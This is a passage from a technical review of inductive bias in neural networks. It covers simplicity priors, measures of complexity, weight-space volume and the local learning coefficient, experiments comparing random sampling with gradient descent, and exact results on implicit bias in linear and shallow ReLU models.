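One study concludes that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which need not be low, and that it should match the task. To test this, the researchers trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depended on the remainder after dividing the list's sum by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label changes more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network generalised only when the divisor was 10. For 7 and 4, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other units solved all three versions once the researchers tuned the scale of their internal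 signals, and the harder versions needed a larger scale.

In another test, each picture showed a digit beside a coloured band, and in the training data both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Networks that preferred functions of medium complexity learned the digits best, and accuracy on the digits was lower for networks that preferred more complex functions.

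An untrained GPT-2, a language model, also followed the pattern. It generated fairly repetitive sequences, and replacing its usual units with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh or sine units made them less so. These results count against treating simplicity as a general property of neural networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data.

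### Obstacles to measuring simplicity

No program can compute K(f) for every function. To find the shortest program that prints a given table, we would have to check the output of every shorter program, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Mingard and colleagues therefore substitute a measure from the Lempel–Ziv family of compression algorithms, which look for repeated patterns in a string. This measure can greatly overstate K. For example, a short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds no useful repetition in them. Its value also depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed.

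The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages, the two values of K differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in the other with the help of an interpreter. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any given string, we can still choose two languages that differ about it by as much as we like, though for two fixed languages the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as strings get longer. The tables in the toy experiments have only 128 bits, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that.

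The stand-in measures of complexity can also disagree. Teney and colleagues found that their three measures were closely correlated across random networks, and Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. However, random networks produce only a narrow range of functions, and the agreement can break down outside that range. For example, the parity of all seven inputs is simple as a program, which only has to count the yeses and check whether the total is odd. But it is as complex as possible when measured by frequency, because changing any single input changes the output.

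Parity is also complex when written in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives such as "the first two inputs are yes, or the third is no". Parity on seven inputs needs 64 alternatives, each specifying all seven values, and no other function of seven inputs needs more. Mingard studied a simplified network with discrete weights in which each architecture corresponds exactly to an expression in this form. Its prior exponentially favours functions with short expressions, and it learns these functions but not those that need long ones. The architecture supplies the language for measuring complexity, so nobody has to choose one, and the resulting measure is computable. Ordinary networks have no such exact correspondence.

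### The volume around a trained network

The probabilities for realistic networks are far too small to estimate by sampling. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the region of weight space around it where behaviour stays nearly the same. They usually measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and altered networks. They weight the region by the distribution of the initial weights, so its volume is the probability that a random initialisation lands in it. Without this weighting, the volume can be infinite. In a set of digit images, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output.

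To estimate the volume, they choose a random direction u and move away from the trained weights until the behaviour has changed by a set amount. The distance travelled is the radius r(u). In the unweighted case, for a network with N weights,

volume = C × average of r(u)^N

where C is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. This is exact if we average over all directions, but with a limited sample the answer is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. The reason is the exponent. With 31 million weights, a direction whose radius is 1% larger contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. Rare directions therefore dominate, and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat, using gradient information that common optimisers already store, and then correcting for the uneven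 sampling. Because the method is right on average and rarely gives an answer that is much too large, they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits would take less space, so the estimate is a poor guide to the length of the network's shortest description.

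It is also not an estimate of P(f), because it covers only one region around one setting of the weights, while P(f) includes every setting that computes the function, such as those produced by swapping hidden units. But the region also contains networks whose behaviour differs slightly from the original.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrinks as a language model trains, which suggests that the model's behaviour becomes more complex. They also found that networks that overfit lie in smaller regions than networks that generalise well. We would expect this if good solutions take up more of the weight space, but it does not establish that training finds them for that reason.

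### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of good solutions shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let θ* be a setting of the weights at which the loss reaches a local minimum, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c above that minimum. For small c,

V(c) ∝ c^λ

approximately, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well.

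A model with two weights illustrates this. If the loss is θ₁² + θ₂², the settings with loss below c form a disc with area πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is θ₁² and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ = 1/2. Reducing c a hundredfold makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller but the strip only ten times narrower. In general, λ equals N/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction. λ is lower when some directions are flatter, which is common in neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

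The coefficient matters because it appears in a formula for the free energy of a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a probability density φ(θ) over the weights and updates it on n examples. If L(θ) is the average loss on these examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the free energy is

F(n) = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

The integral is the total probability that the learner gave to the observed labels in advance. It plays the same role as the total P(f) of all functions that fit the data, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. For large n, Watanabe's theory gives

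F(n) ≈ nL(θ*) + λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + constant

The first term is the total loss at the best setting, so it measures how well the network fits the data. The second is a penalty for complexity. With n examples, only settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the integral. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. The third term is a small correction involving k, which is usually 1 but can be larger when flat directions cross. For the loss (θ₁θ₂)², which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/2 and k is 2. The last term covers everything that does not grow with n, including the density that φ gives to the region of near-minimal loss.

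The formula can be applied to separate regions of the weight space to see which one the learner favours. Suppose region A has λ = 50 and region B has λ = 500, but the average loss in B is lower by 0.001. With a million examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 1,000 relative to A's, but its extra complexity raises it by 450 × ln(1,000,000), or about 6,200, so the learner favours A. With ten million examples, the better fit lowers it by 10,000 and the complexity raises it by about 7,300, so the learner favours B. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour a simpler solution that fits slightly worse, then switch to a more complex one that fits better as data accumulate.

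Unlike K(f), λ does not depend on a choice of programming language, but it describes only the rate at which the volume shrinks, so two regions with the same λ can differ greatly in size. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer to estimate the volume itself, at realistic values of c. They also point out that the usual estimates of λ require many passes through the data. The free-energy formula holds only in the limit of many examples, and it describes a Bayesian learner, which a network trained by gradient descent may or may not resemble.

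### The dispute over simplicity

Mingard and colleagues connect their results with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data, with weights that fall exponentially with program length. Since the prior of a ReLU network also falls exponentially with complexity, they suggest that the theory behind this method may help explain deep learning.

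Sterkenburg accepts that the measured prior is interesting and that its match with real data may be significant, but he sees no good reason to treat it as an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity. Solomonoff's method has its guarantees because it includes every computable pattern, and no computable method can have the same guarantees. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. A neural network is a computable predictor, so it must fail on some patterns, and the useful task is to find out which. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if we choose the reference computer to suit it.

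Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to explanations of why interpolating networks generalise. In classical learning theory, "simple" describes a class of functions with low capacity, for which uniform convergence gives a guarantee. In the newer explanations, it describes single functions, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee. They think using the familiar word makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a principle of good method.

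They discuss several ways to defend the assumption. One is to say that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is to say that the way people collect and classify data may leave simple patterns in it. A third is to study each domain separately. They cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical regularities, such as correlations that follow power laws. This last approach seems the most promising because it can be tested, but it gives up the idea of a single preference that works everywhere.

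Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) defend universal induction while conceding much of the criticism. They accept that even Solomonoff's priors can distribute probability in any way over sequences of a given length. They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility. A method is accessible if a short program can specify it, given all the information the learner already has. Long software that anyone can download with a short command is accessible, but next year's sports results are not.

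They illustrate the idea with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic in which 19 counts as 0. Suppose we observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits, but so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which equals 9 instead of 0 at x = 0. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. But we could easily have written a program that settled on the first function after a single observation, whereas picking out the second would have required information equivalent to all three observations.

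The main result of Ebtekar and colleagues bounds the loss of a predictor that averages over all programs, each with access to the learner's information. A program's weight halves with every additional bit of length. The average therefore gives the data at least 2^−1,000 times the probability that any 1,000-bit program gives them, so its total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data are. They also prove a stronger version, in which the excess is at most the information about the data that the program contains and the learner lacks, plus a constant. No short program can create such information, they show, so a program can do substantially better than the average only if some of it was already built in.

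This is a good reply to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, since any language the learner has access to is part of its information. Sterkenburg's other objection remains, because the ideal predictor is still incomputable and the theorem does not cover networks that only resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence for a resemblance preliminary. They cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space, but they leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs. Parity suggests that it does not for ordinary feedforward networks. A very short program computes parity, but Teney and colleagues count it among the tasks that are hard for standard architectures because of its high frequencies.

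## Does the bias come from the architecture or the optimiser?

The architecture and the optimiser both contribute, in proportions that depend on the network, the data and the training settings. When researchers draw random weights until a network fits its training data, the network usually predicts new inputs much better than chance. In most direct comparisons, well-tuned gradient descent does even better.

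### A test without gradient descent

Many researchers argue that the bias comes from the optimiser, because gradient descent picks out unusual weight settings that generalise well from all those that fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, the bias comes from the architecture instead. On this view, settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one.

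Guess-and-check can separate these explanations because it finds networks that fit the training data without gradient descent. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network labels every training example correctly, and draws again if it does not. The networks that pass are a random sample of the weight settings that fit the training data. If they do as well on new inputs as networks trained by gradient descent, the optimiser adds nothing to generalisation. If they do worse, the difference measures what the optimiser adds.

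Guess-and-check takes too many attempts to work on anything but very small training sets. With two classes, a learner that labelled examples by tossing a coin would need 2^n attempts on average to fit n examples, or about 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks are not coin tosses, but the number of attempts they need still rises steeply with n.

### Conflicting experiments

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this problem by using a Gaussian process in place of random networks. Their main task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions were consistent with the training data. They trained a network a million times with stochastic gradient descent, each time from new random weights, and drew a million functions from the Gaussian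 process conditioned on the same data.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior over functions is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimiser makes smaller differences. However, the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and the trained networks had layers of 1,024 units to approximate that limit, so the result may not carry over to narrower networks.

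Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran guess-and-check itself on LeNet, a small convolutional network, drawing its more than 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They reported that the networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and they proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

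Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, calculated after rescaling the weights. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that gradient descent would do "much much better" without grouping the networks by loss, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. They generated 2,000 networks by each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. Stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, but 96.3% when it started from weights on a standard, smaller scale.

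The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check here, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network rescales all the scores equally. But it strongly affects gradient descent. If the correct class outscores the wrong one by z, the loss for that example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^z). This is 0.27 when z = 1 but only about 2 × 10^−9 when z = 20. Large starting weights make z large as soon as the network classifies the examples correctly, so training almost stops at the first fit it reaches.

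Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check, and nearly all of them improved. Weights that generalise well must therefore take up only a small part of the region of weight space that fits these tiny training sets.

Widening the networks raised the accuracy of those trained by gradient descent but hardly changed that of the random networks. Adding layers made the random networks less accurate, while those trained by gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks improve with width, but Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on how the loss is rescaled. When they rescaled it using a measure of how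 quickly the network's output changes with its input, accuracy at a given loss fell with width.

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about gradient descent. They borrowed methods from molecular simulation to estimate a network's entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test performance. In four tasks, the settings that filled the most volume at low training loss generally did better on new data than those stochastic gradient descent reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks.

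### Counting binary networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more. The two studies also differed in their tasks and methods, so this may not be the whole explanation. To test the effect of the amount of data, Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

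Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1. The base network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights in total. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider version has 128 hidden units instead of 64, which doubles the number of weights. The base network has 2^75,958 possible settings, about 10^22,866. Pakman and colleagues wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that takes a random walk through the settings:

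1. Set the estimate of every g(A, Q) to 1 and choose a starting setting.
2. Propose flipping the signs of a few weights, usually between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), based on the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record a visit to that pair.
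5. Once all pairs have had a similar number of visits, replace f with its square root and reset the visit counts. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose a million times as many settings score 70% on the test set as 80%. An ordinary random walk would visit the 70% settings about a million times as often. In the Wang–Landau walk, each visit to a score raises the estimate of how many settings have that score and makes the walk less likely to return to it. The walk visits both scores equally often only when their estimates also differ by a factor of a million, so an even spread of visits indicates that the estimates are in the right proportions.

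The method takes much less computation than guess-and-check but is still slow. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps for each of several parallel walks. To keep the runs manageable, Pakman and colleagues counted only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a limited range around the most common value.

The table shows their results as percentages of test images. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training example. The number of such settings falls so steeply on either side of this value that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The other two columns are averages for networks trained with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either the whole training set or a small batch at each step.

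| Data and network | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
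| | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Random sampling beats chance in every row, so the architecture alone provides a useful bias. But random sampling never beats either form of gradient descent. For the base network on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent shrinks from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600.

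The gap does not always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rises to 12.6. The gap to stochastic gradient descent widens between 300 and 600 examples for three of the six combinations of network and dataset. These reversals may be noise, because results for the same network often varied by several points between training runs.

Both methods also have less room to improve as their scores rise, which narrows the gap by itself. If we compare error rates instead, random sampling on MNIST with the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. For all three networks, this ratio is higher at 600 examples than at 30 on MNIST but lower on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure random sampling gets closer to gradient descent only on Fashion-MNIST.

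Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. The figures are consistent with this, but 600 examples are too few to show whether the gap would close. Pakman and colleagues also stress that small networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones, and that they did not set out to model large-scale training.

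They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Settings in the same region of weight space can generalise well on one task and badly on another, whereas P(f) does not depend on the task. If P(f) favours simple functions and the target is simple, settings that generalise well will take up a large volume as a consequence.

Some researchers use "volume" to mean the size of the region around a single solution, rather than the share of the whole space that good solutions occupy. In some experiments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), stochastic gradient descent tended to find solutions that generalised better but lay in smaller regions. A good solution can therefore have a small region around it, whatever share of the space good solutions occupy together.

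### Small networks inside large ones

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that when weights can take only a limited number of values, random networks that fit the data generalise if a much smaller network could do the same task. The main idea is that a large network can contain a copy of a small one in very many ways.

Suppose a network with w units in each layer computes the target function, and we draw random weights for a large network with D layers of W units. We choose w units in each layer of the large network to hold a copy of the small one. These units must have the correct weights from one another and zero weights from all other units. The remaining units can have any incoming weights, because their outputs don't affect the copy. If the small network has fewer layers, the extra layers can pass its values on unchanged.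 The copy therefore fixes only about wW of the W² weights per layer. If each weight has q equally likely values, a random draw contains the copy with probability at least about q^(−wWD).

Every such copy computes the target, so it fits any training set with correct labels. As in the Occam bound, a network with a true error above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The probability that guess-and-check returns one of these bad networks is therefore at most

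e^(−εn) / q^(−wWD) = e^(wWD ln q − εn)

This is no more than δ as long as

ε ≥ (wWD ln q + ln 1/δ) / n

For example, let w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10. The large network has roughly 10 million weights, but the copy fixes only about 100,000 of them. The guarantee therefore becomes informative once n exceeds about 100,000 × ln q, instead of 10 million × ln q. That is still more data than many tasks provide. With fewer examples, most of the networks that fit may still be bad, which is consistent with the poor results of random sampling on 30 images.

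Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to ordinary continuous weights. A random draw then has zero probability of matching any exact copy, so they counted all the settings close enough to a copy to give nearly the same outputs. Their learner draws weights uniformly from all settings between −M and M for which the network's outputs match the n training labels to within a tolerance τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error satisfies

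error < (C wWD log q_eff + log 1/δ) / n

Here the error is the probability that the output for a new input misses the target by more than τ. W and D are the width and depth of the large network, and w and d are those of the small one. C depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. q_eff plays the role of q. Its logarithm grows at most linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors, because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer. The error is therefore of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

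The theorem assumes that the labels are noise-free and that some small w-by-d network, with weights in the same range, matches the target to within τ/2 on every possible input. The large network must be wider than the small one and at least as deep. Inputs must be bounded and drawn independently from one distribution. The bound holds for whichever suitable small network makes it tightest, even if that network is unknown.

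Madhow and Wang also allow m of the training labels to be wrong, which raises the error bound to order W(wD + m)d/n. Their proof adds units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point, so the enlarged network fits the training data but is still right almost everywhere else. When a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly W times that share, ignoring logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

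Unlike the work above, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) compares random sampling with gradient descent. It does so for matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network, in which the learner has to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements by representing it as a product of several others. The number of matrices in the product is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width. The paper proves that random sampling generalises worse as the width grows, and that it does worse than gradient descent in wide factorisations. It also proves that random sampling generalises better as the depth grows.

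The entries of a product of two random matrices approach independent Gaussian variables as the width grows, much as the outputs of wide random networks become Gaussian. Fitting the known entries therefore reveals nothing about the missing ones. Gradient descent can still fill in the missing entries because it can favour matrices with a simple structure.

The effect of width on random sampling seems to depend on the setting. Greater width hurt in these factorisations and made little difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but the wider binary networks did better than the base network in five of six comparisons.

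### Does training erase the starting point?

The prior P(f) describes networks before training, so its influence on the final network depends on how much of the starting point survives. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested one aspect of this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, varying only the scale of its starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5.

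With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread of about 26 points almost unchanged. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent, with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, removed the spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

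These networks normalise the activity between layers, so the scale of most weights has little effect on the functions that untrained networks compute. The spread must therefore come mainly from differences in how training proceeds rather than in P(f). This supports Peleg and Hein's warning that a comparison with gradient descent can depend heavily on the starting scale.

Das and colleagues propose that the effect of the starting scale fades according to a sum over training steps rather than the number of passes through the data. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the sum is

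T = (1/b) Σₖ ηₖ²

where b is the batch size and ηₖ the step size at step k. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 multiplies T by about 17, while making every step ten times larger multiplies it by 100. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 for the same number of passes divides T by 64, because there are an eighth as many steps and each contributes an eighth as much. For weight decay of strength λ, which pulls the weights towards zero, the corresponding sum is λ Σₖ ηₖ.

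Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and measured the spread in the results. With batches of 128, steps ten times larger reduced the spread only to 23.8 points, and steps a hundred times larger reduced it to 8.1. Combining the tenfold increase with strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points. But the experiments varied only the scale of the starting weights, and a network no longer affected by that scale may still be biased by its architecture towards some functions over others.

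## Where is the bias known exactly, and why does the mathematics stop there?

Mathematicians can describe the inductive bias exactly for a few simplified models: linear predictors, some linear networks with several layers, networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, and infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed. None of these models has several nonlinear layers whose features change during training, as ordinary deep networks do. Mathematicians have also proved that no informative function of the weights exactly describes the bias of even a single ReLU unit trained on squared error.

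### Linear predictors

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. Each gradient step on the squared error adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If training starts from zero, the weights therefore stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), and they end at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits.

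The same argument works for any number of examples. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights that fit the data and have the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) describes how researchers then looked for a similar rule for neural networks, a function R of the weights such that training ends at the solution with the lowest R among those that fit the data.

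Classification needs a different rule because the loss has no lowest point. If a linear classifier separates two classes perfectly, multiplying its weights by ten makes every prediction more confident and lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that their direction nevertheless converges. It approaches the direction with the maximum margin, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. This is the direction of the solution to

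minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i

where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1.

We can follow the process with two examples. Multiply each input by its label, so that a correct classifier gives both a positive output, and let the results be (2, 0) and (0, 1). The exponential loss e^(−2w₁) + e^(−w₂) behaves like the logistic loss once the predictions are confident. Starting from zero with very small steps, the weights at time t are

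w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t)

The classifier gets both examples right as soon as training begins. At first w₁ is about twice w₂, because the first input is larger. But the maximum-margin solution is (½, 1), so w₂ must end up twice as large as w₁. The ratio w₂/w₁ is 1.67 at t = 1,000, 1.82 at a million and 1.90 at a trillion. Halving the ratio's remaining distance from 2 requires roughly squaring the training time.

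This matches the general rate of 1/ln t that *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives for the theorem. It also shows that the result extends to losses that fall faster than any power of the output, but not to losses with heavier tails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly turning it. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow turn helps explain why continuing to train can be worthwhile after the training error reaches zero.

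When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions separate the data, and some of them generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation for classifiers with a large margin. So the bias explains generalisation in this case, as long as the data allow a large margin. But the theorem takes the inputs as given, so it doesn't cover how a network turns pixels into features that a linear classifier can separate.

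Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without biases have this property. According to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li also saw the margin keep growing in networks that had already fitted MNIST or CIFAR images. For deep networks, however, theorems of this kind guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change in the weights improves the margin to first order. This may not be the solution with the largest margin. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (2026) proves a stationary-point result, under three assumptions, for models that process a sequence by updating an internal state.

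### Linear networks with several layers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no other operation between them. With two layers it computes W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved these learning dynamics for the two-layer case.

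They split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The strength s of a component measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated. Let a be the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to the output pattern, so that the network's current estimate of s is ab. With squared error, very small steps and suitable units of time,

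da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight changes at a rate that depends on the other. If the two start equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the component is half learned at

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

Starting from u₀ = 0.01, a component of strength 3 is half learned at t = ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95, and one of strength 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. In a one-layer network, the corresponding weight follows dw/dt = s − w, so every component that starts from zero is half learned at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength. The table shows the share of each component that the networks have learned at different times.

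| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 6% | 61% |
| 1.50 | 96% | 17% | 78% |
| 2.30 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 4.00 | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The rank of a matrix is the number of its components with non-zero strength. At time 1.5, the two-layer network has learned nearly all of the strong component but little of the weak one, so the matrix it computes is close to one of rank 1.

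The solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that keep the components from interfering with one another. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a network of tanh units on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expect that agreement to depend on the task. If training continues, every component reaches full strength, and the network computes the same function that a one-layer network would learn. The theorem therefore describes the order in which the components are learned, not which function the network ends with when several fit equally well.

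In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights, and the product of the chain acts as that input's weight. Vardi and Shamir cite a theorem by Woodworth and colleagues in which the bias depends on the scale of the starting weights. Training approximately minimises the Euclidean norm of the input weights from a large start, and the sum of their absolute values from a very small one. For example, if fitting the data requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, a large start leads close to (1, 2), while a very small start leads close to (0, 2.5), where the absolute values sum to 2.5 instead of 3. A very small start therefore favours solutions that use few inputs. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) characterises the bias for any number of layers and for steps of ordinary size, provided they are not too large. These networks still compute only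 linear functions of their inputs.

### The cost of a function

ReLU networks with one hidden layer can compute nonlinear functions, and theorists know exactly which functions a penalty on their squared weights favours. For a function f, let R(f) be half the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding biases, among all such networks that compute f, with any number of hidden units. Training with this penalty then amounts to fitting the data while keeping R(f) low.

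For networks with a single input, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that

cost of f = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope from left to right, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. The other term adds the slopes at the two far ends.

A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v puts a kink in the function, where the slope changes by |wv|. Many pairs of weights have the same product, and the penalty is smallest when |w| = |v|, where it equals |wv|. The total penalty is therefore the total size of the kinks, which the integral measures, except that straight lines are also penalised. The function |x| has a penalty of 2 because its slope changes from −1 to 1. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but its slope is 1 at both ends, so its penalty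 is also 2.

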